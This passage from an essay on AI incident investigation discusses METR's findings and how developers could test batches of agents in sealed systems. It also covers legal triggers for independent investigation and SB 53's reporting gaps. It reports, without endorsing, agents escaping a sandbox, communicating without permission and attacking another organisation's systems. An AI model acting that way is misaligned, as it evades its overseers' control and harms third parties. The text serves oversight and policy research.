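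METR's findings could lead to a study of that kind. Before running a new model in large numbers, a developer could give batches of agents impossible tasks in a sealed copy of its systems, and require stronger isolation if any batch began to communicate without permission. The inquiry also suggests counting batches rather than agents, because more than 90% of the agents active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. A batch of 1,000 agents is therefore much closer to one trial than to 1,000, and counting agents would greatly overstate the evidence. If no agents communicated without permission in ten batches, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of batches would do so.

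Experiments designed around a specific decision can also help exploratory research. Active Site designed its laboratory trial to answer one question about novices, but it kept notebooks detailed enough for other researchers to later explore why AI hadn't helped more.

A decision rule can also determine when an open-ended inquiry begins. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong forum version of METR's report, objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that US transport crash investigators have. The reader suggested requiring this by law for any incident above a predetermined severity. Investigators would then be free to follow the evidence, and the company couldn't choose whether to admit them or what they could ask.

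Lawmakers would have to define severity carefully. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. A trigger that used the same definition would have missed the incident that prompted the proposal. A broader trigger might cover any case in which a developer's agents access another organization's systems without permission, even if no one has shown serious harm.
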